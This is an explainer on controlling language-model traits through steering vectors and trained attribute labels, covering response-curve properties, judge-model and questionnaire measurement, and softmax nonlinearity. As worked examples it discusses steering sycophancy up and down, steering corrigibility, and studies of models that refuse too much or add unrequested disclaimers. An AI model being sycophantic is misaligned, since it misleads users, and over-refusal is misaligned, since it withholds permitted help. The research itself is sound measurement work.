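# Controlling the strength of language model traits: how predictably steering vectors and trained attribute labels work

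## Two ways to set the level of a trait

Large language models differ in how readily they agree with users and how much they hedge. A disposition like these that comes in degrees is a *trait*, and researchers have built several controls that let a developer raise or lower a trait without building a new model from scratch. Each control has an adjustable number, the *control setting*. Researchers have to test how the text changes as this number goes up.

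Suppose a developer wants a model that is 60 out of 100 agreeable. Usually a second language model acts as judge and scores each response from 0 to 100 against a written rubric for agreeableness. This number is the *trait score*. Some studies use human raters or a personality questionnaire instead. Scores vary between responses, so one might get 45 and the next 80. The developer's target is therefore a mean trait score of 60 over many questions.

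The developer can try to reach that level by *steering*, which means adding something to the model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its trained weights. Or the developer can use *attribute conditioning*, which means training the model on responses labeled for agreeableness, then giving it the label for 60 when it writes.

### Steering with a vector

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability of a whole text X as the product of its token probabilities, P(X) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎). For controlled generation, it adds a condition C that every token probability depends on, giving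 P(X | C) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎, C).

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) use this term in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, taking it from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). In GPT-2-XL, one of the models that Turner and colleagues steered, the vector is 1,600 numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, traced features that earlier layers write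 into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read out. So if a developer adds a vector to the stream halfway up the stack, every later layer computes with the altered stream.

Which vector? For agreeableness, the recipe goes roughly like this. Collect a few hundred questions, and for each one write an agreeable response and a disagreeable one. Run all of them through the model and record the residual stream at one chosen layer. Average the recordings from the agreeable responses to get a mean vector μ₊, and average those from the disagreeable responses to get μ₋. The steering vector is the difference,

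v = μ₊ − μ₋.

Both sets answer the same questions, so whatever comes from the topic mostly cancels in the subtraction. What remains is, with luck, the thing that separates agreeable text from disagreeable text. During generation the software then replaces each residual vector h at that layer by

h + αv,

where α is the *steering coefficient*, or in the words of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the trait, a negative α pushes away from it, and α = 0 leaves the model as it was.

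Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of thousands. If the agreeable responses average (3, 1) and the disagreeable ones average (1, 2), then v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). If the model's residual vector partway through a reply is (2, 2), a coefficient of 0.5 changes it to (3, 1.5), and a coefficient of −1 changes it to (0, 3).

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B. They then prompted the model with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. With a coefficient of 2, the model called this a great idea and listed its benefits, while with −2 it politely declined to recommend the diet.

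Published versions of the recipe differ in details that change what α means. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, with two copies of each question that differed only in the answer letter at the end, and recorded the activations at that letter. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) takes 100 questions that each state a false belief, averages the activations over every token of a sycophantic and a truthful answer, and scales the resulting vector to length one before adding it at three neighbouring layers. Setting α = 1 moves the stream by the average gap between the two sets of responses if the vector is unscaled, but by one unit of length if it is a unit vector, so an α of 4 in one study is not the same dose as an α of 4 in another. In the toy case, the gap is about 2.24 long, so the unit vector gives less than half the push at the same α.

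Even within one setup, a developer can't tell from a coefficient of 4 how agreeable the text will be. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persona Dosing* that a coefficient has no behavioural meaning of its own, and that the same coefficient can produce different levels of expression for different traits and in different models. A developer who wants a level of 60 has to try some values of α and score the output.

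### Concepts as directions

The usual explanation for why adding one fixed vector can shift a trait as diffuse as agreeableness is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, state it informally as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in a space of activations. The standard example comes from older word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so a single "gender" vector takes you from one to the other. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as transformer models that lay out the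 days of the week in a circle. Steering a trait only requires that the model represent that trait linearly, but Lee and colleagues argue that finding a direction for one feature in one model is poor evidence about other features or other models. For sycophancy, their survey lists studies that report linear representations in Claude 3 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the basis for steering vectors but lists ways in which it holds only approximately: directions can drift from layer to layer, magnitudes can saturate, and the directions for different features are rarely exactly perpendicular, so steering along one also shifts the others slightly. The hypothesis is also about where a concept is represented inside the model, while a developer with a target of 60 cares about the level of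 the trait in the output.

### Training on labels

Attribute conditioning moves the work into training. Take a question about repainting a kitchen, and a response that a rater has scored at 60 for agreeableness. The training example puts the label in front of the response:

> Should I paint my kitchen bright orange? `agreeableness:60` Orange could look great in there, though I'd try it on one wall first.

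Other examples in the set have different labels. A flat "no, it will look awful" might be labelled 10 and a gushing yes 95. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of each response more probable given the question and the label. It minimises −∑ log P(yₜ | a, x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the question, a the label and y the response. This is the ordinary language-modelling loss with a added to the condition. Over many examples, the model learns to use the label to predict what sort of text comes next. At generation, when somebody asks a new question, such as whether to quit a job, the software inserts the same string, `agreeableness:60`, and the model continues from there.

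The best-known system of this kind is NVIDIA's SteerLM. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels each response on seven attributes, with strings such as `quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0`, and places the string immediately before the assistant's answer. The code in NVIDIA's tutorial, *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, uses the same order at generation, with the chosen labels between the question and the model's answer. The people or models that rate the training responses set the scale. SteerLM's labels are whole numbers from 0 to 9, so a request for 60 out of 100 converts to 5.4 and has to be rounded to 5. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had about 200 human annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On that scale, 60 and 50 both become 2.

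Still, unlike a steering coefficient, a label has an intended meaning. A 5 is supposed to produce the sort of text that raters scored 5, but it may not. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM method does not explicitly make the generated responses match the requested attributes. SteerLM's main training objective is to predict labelled text, and the model could learn to rely on the label heavily, slightly or only at the extremes.

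In Dong and colleagues' own demonstration, raising the humor setting changed their 43-billion-parameter model's answers abruptly on one prompt and more gradually on another. Asked to tell a joke, the model replied that it didn't know any when humor was set to 6 or lower, and told one at 9. Asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a long list of activities at settings from 0 to 3, added a cheeky reminder to brush your teeth at 6, and replied with a flirtatious one-liner at 9. Results from two prompts are little evidence of the average effect over many.

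The two methods also need very different amounts of computing power. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. Dong and colleagues used 16 machines with eight processors each for training.

### Numbers in the prompt, and scaled adapters

Two other related controls are numeric instructions and low-rank adapters. With a *numeric instruction*, the user states the level in the prompt ("answer as someone whose agreeableness is 60 out of 100") and relies on what the model already associates with such numbers. This requires no training or changes to activations. A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA (for low-rank adaptation), is a small trained addition to the weights. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and the model computes with W + sBA instead, where B and A are thin matrices with relatively few entries. If a developer trains the adapter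 on agreeable text, the scale s becomes a control for agreeableness, and s = 0 restores the original model. Low-rank adaptation also takes fewer computing resources than full training, and Dong and colleagues mention it as an alternative to the full training that SteerLM uses.

### History

The label route goes back at least to 2019, when Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model, *CTRL*, on text with "control codes" in front of it. Most codes named a source or a topic, such as Wikipedia or horror stories, but the code for product reviews included a numerical rating. A rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case. In 2023, SteerLM extended the idea to conversations and to several graded attributes at once. The format is still in use, and *Steerable by Design* (2026), which is about building control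 in during pretraining, includes a SteerLM-style baseline trained on 361,018 conversations. The vector route is more recent in its present form. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which makes a vector from one pair of prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Later that year, Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise and called the method Contrastive Activation Addition. In 2025, work on "persona vectors" automated the writing of the contrasting prompts.

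### Why predictability matters

An unpredictable control is mostly a nuisance for users. Someone who turns down an assistant's flattery slider by a tenth expects the assistant to become a little franker. They will be annoyed if nothing changes until the fourth step and the assistant then becomes rude.

Predictable control matters more to researchers, because many experiments need a trait at several levels. Jin and colleagues note that studying how sycophancy affects people requires intelligible responses that agree with the same user premise to different degrees. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* tests defences by using increasing positive coefficients to put a model under increasing sycophantic pressure. If the top three coefficients all produce the same amount of sycophancy, such an experiment has fewer distinct conditions than its design suggests, and a defence may seem to withstand increasing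 pressure when the pressure did not increase.

Safety uses depend on a trait changing in the expected direction as well as by the expected amount. A developer who subtracts a sycophancy vector relies on getting less sycophancy, and still less with a larger coefficient. Dong and colleagues suggest letting users control only some attributes, since a toxicity setting could be misused. A developer might instead cap that setting at 3, but the cap works only if settings below 3 never give more toxic text than 3 does. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also describe steering strength as difficult to choose, because the intended behaviour does not appear if it is too low and the model degrades beyond repair if it is too high.

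In early work, Panickssery and colleagues wrote that their coefficient allows "precise control over the degree of the targeted behavior", but their results were more mixed. On 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour, they measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer showing the behaviour, at coefficients of −1, 0 and +1. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction from humans, the probabilities were 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83. They rose as intended, but the second increase was more than twice the size of the first. For sycophancy they were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the sycophancy vector made the model slightly *less* likely to choose the sycophantic answer. With 50 questions, a drop of 0.03 may well be noise, but the vector still failed to produce the intended rise. Three years later, *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional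 Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) still has the goal of moving sycophancy consistently in both directions. The developer who wants 60 needs to know whether turning the control up raises the trait steadily and by a known amount.

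## What monotone, linear and calibrated control mean

The developer who wants an agreeableness of 60 can measure the mean trait score at one control setting after another. The results form the *response curve*,

s(u) = E[trait score at setting u],

where u is the control setting and E is the average over the questions and over the random sampling of responses. Jin and colleagues define the curve this way and pair it with a second curve, a(u), for coherence, which is a judge's score for how intelligible the responses are. People who call a control "predictable" can mean several different things about the shape of s, and a control can have some of these properties without the others.

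### Properties of a response curve

The weakest property is *directional control*, which means that the trait tends to increase as the setting increases over its whole range. The usual statistic is the slope of the line that best fits the measured means, and control is directional if the slope is positive. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses this slope as its steerability score, fitting a line through the mean results at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope also gives the strength of the control, in trait points per unit of setting.

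*Monotone control* is stricter. A higher setting must never give a lower mean trait score. Researchers usually check this with Spearman's correlation, which correlates the ranks of the settings with the ranks of the means and equals 1 when the two orders match. Means of 10, 50, 50 and 90 never fall, but the tie lowers the correlation to 0.95. Swapping two neighbouring means lowers it to 0.8 when there are four settings but only to 0.99 when there are ten, so a correlation of 0.99 doesn't rule out a reversal. The largest drop in mean score between neighbouring settings is more informative.

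Under *linear control*, equal steps in the setting give equal steps in the mean score, so s(u) = a + bu for some constants a and b. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, however shallow.

*Calibrated control* means that a request for r produces a mean score of r, or s(r) = r. The *mean absolute error* averages the distances |s(r) − r| over the requests. The *root mean squared error* (RMSE) squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large misses more weight. Both errors require a setting in the units of the trait score, such as the label `agreeableness:60`. A raw steering coefficient isn't in those units, so it can give monotone or linear control but has no calibration error without a table that converts scores into coefficients.

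Finally, the *reachable range* is the set of scores that the available settings can produce. Most researchers also require a minimum level of coherence, because a high score is useless if the text is incoherent. Jin and colleagues require a mean coherence of at least 75 out of 100.

### Three invented curves

Suppose three controls each receive requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80, and produce these mean scores:

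| Control | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | Spearman | Pearson | Slope | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 10 | 12 | 15 | 90 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 23.3 |
| Curve B | 45 | 48 | 51 | 54 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 17 |
| Curve C | 20 | 60 | 55 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 6.3 |

Curve A is monotone, but its score barely changes until the last step. Its mean error is 23.3. A broken control that always produces 50 would do better, missing by 30, 10, 10 and 30, or 20 on average. Curve B is straight, but raising the request by 60 points raises the score by only 9. If the developer excluded the requests for 20 and 80 as unreachable, B's mean error would fall from 17 to 8.5 without any change in the control. This is why Jin and colleagues report the number of reachable requests next to the error.

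Curve C has by far the lowest error, but it is the only one of the three where raising the setting can lower the score. A developer who wants roughly the right level would choose C. For a toxicity control, however, capping the setting at 40 would still allow a score of 60, which is higher than the score at the forbidden setting of 60.

Exact calibration implies all the other properties, since s(r) = r is a straight line with a slope of 1. A low *average* error doesn't imply them, but a limit on the worst error can guarantee the right order. If every mean is within e of its request, the means for any two requests more than 2e apart must be in the right order. For requests 20 points apart, this guarantee requires every error to be below 10, so it doesn't cover C, which misses by 20 at the request for 40.

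Researchers sometimes conflate these properties. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports a "monotonic relationship" between the steering coefficient and the trait, then calls it "predictable linearity". Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, control the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) on a scale from 0 to 100, and report Pearson's correlation as "monotonicity". By that measure, curve C (0.91) would be more monotone than curve A (0.81), when in fact A is more monotone. Cho and colleagues report RMSE separately. As a reference point, they note that always producing 50 gives an RMSE of 28.9 if the requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

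### Changing the numbers on the dial

How straight a curve is depends on the numbers assigned to its settings. If we relabel curve A's four settings 10, 12, 15 and 90, the measured points lie exactly on a straight line and each label matches its score, even though the text hasn't changed.

A control with any continuous, strictly increasing response curve s can be calibrated by relabeling its settings. When a user asks for w, the control runs at the old setting u for which s(u) = w, so the response is w. Jin and colleagues calibrate their control with a version of this method.

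Relabelling that keeps the settings in order cannot remove a reversal. Suppose u₁ is lower than u₂ but s(u₁) is higher than s(u₂). Any such relabelling still gives u₁ the lower label and leaves both mean scores unchanged, so the higher label still gives the lower score. The developer with curve C could delete one of the two middle settings, but would lose a level. They could also swap the two labels, but then the dial would no longer follow the order of the underlying control, and they would have to measure every setting in between to know what it does.

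So a reversal is a worse defect than a bend, but bends cause problems too. On curve A, the score climbs 75 points between the settings of 60 and 80, or nearly 4 points per unit, so a small change in the model or the questions that shifts the steep part sideways would change the score a lot. Relabelling also can't add settings. If a control accepts only these four values, no choice of labels will produce a score between 15 and 90. SteerLM's whole-number labels have this limitation.

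A relabelling may not carry over to another model either. The evidence comes from *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, in which Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed metrics for the range, calibration and consistency of this kind of control. They used ten levels, from 0 to 9, for anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. They controlled the level either with a phrase in the prompt, such as "mildly annoyed" or "utterly livid", or with representation engineering, a form of steering. For each model and attribute, they tried about 20 candidate settings on held-out questions and kept the sequence of ten that worked best, so in effect they chose the labels after seeing the curve.

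The best phrases differed between models. For formality level 3, the best phrase was "highly inappropriate" with GPT-4 and a phrase for neutral with Llama 2 70B. Sometimes even the order of the phrases differed. When Zhou and colleagues chose the phrases for GPT-4 using only other models, its calibration error for understandability rose from 0.69 to 2.30. Steering was less well calibrated than prompting in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and attribute where they tried both, though they tested only one of several steering methods, on models from 2023.

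### The average and the single answer

Control can be calibrated on average even if every response is far from the requested score. If the request is 60, and half the responses score 20 and the other half score 100, the control is perfectly calibrated at 60, but every response is off by 40 points. Jin and colleagues state that their targets fix the mean over questions and samples, and that individual answers can deviate.

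Zhou and colleagues measure the two separately. Their calibration metric, Mean-MAE, first averages the ratings of all responses at a level c, giving r̄(c). It then compares this with an evenly spaced target,

r*(c) = R_min + (c/9)(R_max − R_min),

where R_min and R_max are the ends of the desired range, and averages the absolute differences over the ten levels. Their consistency metric, Mean-STD, is the standard deviation of the ratings within a level, again averaged over the levels. For GPT-4 with anger phrases, the calibration error was 0.51 and the spread was 1.03 in the same units. The spread was larger than the calibration error for all five attributes, so GPT-4 hit the right level on average much more reliably than it did in any one answer.

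Some of the spread comes from random sampling and some from differences between questions. On some questions, the trait can fall while the average rises. A monotone average is enough for a researcher comparing groups of conversations, but a user with one question also needs a small spread.

The spread also makes a reversal harder to detect. Suppose each mean on curve C comes from 100 independent responses with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of the difference between two means is then about 4.2 points, so the drop from 60 to 55 could easily be noise. Ten responses to each of ten questions carry less information than 100 independent ones, because responses to the same question resemble each other.

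A response curve for one trait also doesn't show what else changed. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat a request as a point in a space of several text attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1. They split the error into *miscalibration*, which is too much or too little movement in the requested direction, and *side effects*, which are movement in other directions. Suppose a user wants the reading difficulty of a text raised from 0.3 to 0.7 with its length kept at 0.5, and the rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a length of 0.8. Difficulty fell short by 0.1 of the requested 0.4, a miscalibration of 0.25. Length should have stayed the same but rose by 0.3, a side effect equal to 71% of the total distance moved (about 0.42).

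Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts and measured difficulty, formality, vocabulary and length with fixed formulas, so that a judge model's errors couldn't be mistaken for the rewriting model's. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest side effects of the Llama models they compared, but its median side effect was still 0.718 on this scale.

### Judge models and human raters

There is no formula for traits such as agreeableness, so most studies use a judge model to score them. Jin and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini. They take the probability it assigns to each whole number from 0 to 100 as its next token, then average the numbers, weighted by those probabilities. If the judge assigns 0.6 to "70" and 0.3 to "80", the score is (0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 80)/0.9, or about 73.3.

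A judge's scores depend partly on the numerical scale it uses, so a decimal place can suggest more precision than a score has. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the responses, criteria and judge the same and changed only the scale, for instance from 0–5 to 0–100. After all scores were converted to a 0–100 scale, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Averages changed less. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, switching from 0–5 to 0–100 moved 24% of the scores by more than 10 points but the mean by only 0.7. The study covered judgments of quality and correctness, so the figures for traits could be different, but scores were more sensitive to the scale on tasks that call for judgment than on tasks with a checkable answer.

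There is a deeper problem with the units. A judge's scores may be *ordinal*, meaning that 80 is more than 70 and 70 is more than 60, but the two steps need not be the same amount of agreeableness. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a statistical model for such scores, the many-facet Rasch model. In this model, the log-odds of a response getting score k rather than k − 1 are

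θ − δ − ρ − τₖ,

where θ is the underlying quantity, δ is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the severity of the judge and τₖ is the threshold for that step. The model estimates the thresholds from data and doesn't assume that they are evenly spaced. If they aren't, a response curve that is straight in judge points is bent in θ, and linearity becomes a property of the rubric as much as of the control.

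Even monotone control can depend on the scale. If a low setting gives two responses that both score 50, and a higher setting gives one response at 20 and one at 90, the mean rises from 50 to 55. A stricter judge might rank all the responses identically but give 70 where the first judge gave 90, and the mean would then fall from 50 to 45. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* warns of this kind of inversion when people average ordinal scores, and collecting more data doesn't fix it. A safer check is to plot the share of responses above 20, above 40 and so on. If the share rises with the setting at every possible cutoff, the mean rises on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

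Judges order responses reasonably well when the differences are large. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) validates its trait judge against people on pairs where one response scored below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs is good evidence about the ends of a response curve, but very little evidence about the difference between 55 and 60. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) treats fine-grained judge scores as unreliable and uses its judge only to sort text into three classes. *Rating the Raters* (2026) built one measurement scale for hate speech from human ratings and another from model ratings. The two scales ordered comments similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916, but placed some of the rating items at different points.

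Comparing two responses seems to be easier than giving each an absolute score. The human annotators in *Feedback Forensics* (2025) were more consistent about which response showed more of a trait than about whether the trait applied at all. Zhou and colleagues build their ratings from comparisons. GPT-4 picks the angrier of two responses, and the Elo system turns many such choices into ratings. A gap of 100 points means a 64% chance that the higher-rated response is picked as angrier. "Let's work on this issue together" belongs to a group averaging 860 for anger, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" to one averaging 2134. When people judged pairs of sentences, they picked the higher-rated one about as often as the ratings predicted. Equal gaps on this scale can at least be interpreted as equal odds of being picked.

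Using several judge models guards against the quirks of any one judge, but not against a bias they share. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three judge models rate responses from 25 models. For verbosity, the judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. A control that made responses longer could therefore raise the judges' verbosity score more than readers would notice. Human ratings are imperfect too. The raters agreed only modestly about single responses, and their ratings became useful after averaging over a median of 37 per model. Across the five traits studied, the averaged human and judge ratings had a mean correlation of 0.51.

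### Questionnaires

The other common way to measure a trait is a personality questionnaire. The researcher shows the model statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", asks it to rate each from 1 to 5, and adds up the ratings for each trait. This takes little effort and gives scores that are easy to compare, but it measures how the model describes itself, while the developer wants to know how the model treats users.

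Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether models' self-reported traits predict their behavior. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking, social bias, two aspects of honesty, and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, the model answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score depended on whether the model changed its answer. Each condition had 27 runs, from three system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on humans would predict, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model reached 82% and was the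 only one clearly above chance.

In their second experiment, which bears more directly on control, Han and colleagues used three prompting methods to give the models an agreeable persona, then tested whether the results predicted the persona's presence. Self-reported agreeableness predicted it strongly, with logistic regression coefficients between about 3.6 and 4.4. At 3.95, a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds that the persona was present by about 52. Sycophancy barely predicted it, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32. Results were similar for a self-regulation persona, with coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9 for the questionnaire and −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking. Judged by the questionnaire alone, the persona prompt would have looked like an excellent control.

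One objection is that agreeableness was never going to predict sycophancy very well, because broad personality traits rarely have a correlation above 0.20 with specific behaviours even in humans. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same team, raises this objection and tests 11 models with questions about the behaviour itself, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation over risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty was 0.40, which is in the human range. For the best Big Five traits, it was 0.06 to 0.07.

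But the better questions worked partly because the model could still see its own answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questionnaire into a separate conversation, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Sycophantic behaviour had a correlation of −0.02 between the two arrangements, so there was no stable tendency for a questionnaire to measure. The conditions in this test differed only in temperature, random seed and system prompt, which may not have varied sycophancy much, but giving the models distinct personas raised the correlation only to 0.09.

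Another objection is that questionnaires written for humans ask about the wrong things. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) argue that models' answers to personality tests don't fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. Contreras addressed this objection by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The questionnaire had high internal consistency, but its scores correlated with the human ratings at an average of 0.09. Human and judge ratings of guardedness, roughly how cautious a model is, correlated at 0.63, so models did differ visibly in caution, but self-reported guardedness correlated with the human ratings at −0.14.

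Contreras compared 25 models with each other, and a questionnaire that can't rank them might still detect a change within one model. Han and colleagues examined such changes in their persona experiment, where questionnaire scores changed but sycophancy mostly didn't. A developer who turns down a sycophancy control should therefore score the model's replies to users in fresh conversations rather than rely on its self-reports.

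## Why a linear representation does not give a linear response

If a model represents agreeableness as a direction, it is tempting to conclude that doubling the steering coefficient doubles the change in agreeableness. The argument goes like this:

1. The model represents the trait as a direction in its activations.
2. The steering vector v points in that direction.
3. Adding αv changes that trait and nothing else.
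4. The later layers and the output pass the change on in proportion.
5. Therefore the mean trait score is a straight line in α.

Even if the linear representation hypothesis holds perfectly for a trait, the model does not respond linearly to steering. The model's last step turns scores into probabilities, and a probability can't keep rising in a straight line because it can't go above 1.

### Detecting a trait and pushing along it

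Park and colleagues distinguish three things that people mean by a linear representation. One is the "king" and "queen" pattern, in which parallel vectors separate word pairs with the same difference in meaning. Another is that a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can detect the concept. The third is that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They prove that the three meanings agree if one measures angles with what they call a causal inner product. Under this measure, the vectors for any two concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

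Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B and found a shared direction for all but one, the relation between a thing and its part. But they had to express every concept as pairs of single words, so they tested things like verb endings, capital letters and French versus Spanish, and not traits like agreeableness, which can't be expressed that way.

There is some evidence that no single steering vector works best for a behavioural trait across all inputs. *Curveball Steering* (2026) sorted activations from a corrigibility dataset into clusters, computed a steering vector for each one, and found that the best direction and strength differed between clusters. Curved representations cause a similar problem. If the weekdays are laid out in a circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the inside of the circle, where there are no days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the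 Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) notes that the effects of adding a straight vector are much less clear in such cases. Steering can still work when a representation isn't perfectly linear, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* treats a partial fit as often good enough.

Even if a trait has a direction, the extracted vector may point in a different one. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) tried to steer Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B towards appropriateness, which they defined as complying with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. A probe could tell appropriate answers from inappropriate ones with about 90% accuracy in the late layers of Llama 2 7B Chat. But steering along the appropriateness direction changed how often the models complied with both harmful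 and harmless requests, so it controlled compliance rather than appropriateness. Across the other concepts, which included humor and creativity, detection accuracy correlated weakly or not at all with steering performance, with truthfulness the only clear exception.

The same thing could easily happen with agreeableness. If the agreeable responses in the contrast set are also longer and more enthusiastic, the difference of means includes length and enthusiasm.

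A misaligned steering vector does not by itself make the response nonlinear. Suppose the vector v is at 60° to the trait's true direction. Its component along the trait is then half its length (cos 60° = 0.5), and its perpendicular component is 87% of its length (sin 60° ≈ 0.87). The developer gets weaker control and more side effects, but the push along the trait is still proportional to the steering coefficient α.

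### Changing only one trait

In the ideal case, steering one trait has no side effects. According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), this requires that the projection of the activations onto a concept's direction gives the strength of that concept, and that concepts that don't logically interfere have perpendicular directions. Park and colleagues prove a version of this result, in which adding the vector for female raises the probability of "queen" given that the next word is "king" or "queen", but doesn't change the probability of "King" given that the next word is "king" or "King".

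In tests with contexts such as "Long live the", raising the steering strength α from 0 to 0.4 increased the log probability ratio of "queen" to "king" but left the log probability ratio of "King" to "king" about the same.

The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they look. The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that such orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so two concepts can be nearly perpendicular even if the model has done nothing to separate them.

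Park and colleagues' theorem also covers only concepts that can vary independently of each other. Agreeableness and sycophancy probably can't, because it is hard to imagine a reply that is both extremely sycophantic and disagreeable. There is no reason to expect a vector for one to leave the other unchanged.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its *logit*. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds relative to all the other tokens by e, or about 2.7.

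Suppose that everything before this step works exactly as the tempting argument requires. Each unit of α adds 1 to the logit of an agreeable opening word, "Absolutely", and leaves all other logits alone. If the word starts with a probability of 0.05, the probabilities are:

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

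The first unit of α adds 0.08 to the probability p, the third adds 0.23 and the sixth adds only 0.07. This S-shaped curve is called a *sigmoid*. The *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise in a straight line, starting at −2.94 and increasing by exactly 1 with each unit of α. The slope of the probability is p(1 − p) per unit of log-odds, which is 0.0475 at the start and 0.25 when p is 0.5. The same small increase in α therefore changes the probability about five times as much at p = 0.5 as at the start.

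The linear change that Park and colleagues predict is also in log-odds. In one of their examples, the most likely word after "Long live the" is "king" with no steering and "Queen" at α = 0.1. By α = 0.4, "king" is no longer among the five most likely words.

A trait usually shows up in many words, and steering doesn't raise all of them at the same rate. Suppose a reply can open with "It" (probability 0.90), "Sure" (0.09) or "Absolutely" (0.01), and each unit of α adds 0, 1 and 2 to their logits:

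| α | "It" | "Sure" | "Absolutely" | "Sure" or "Absolutely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.261 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.574 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 0.867 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 0.975 |
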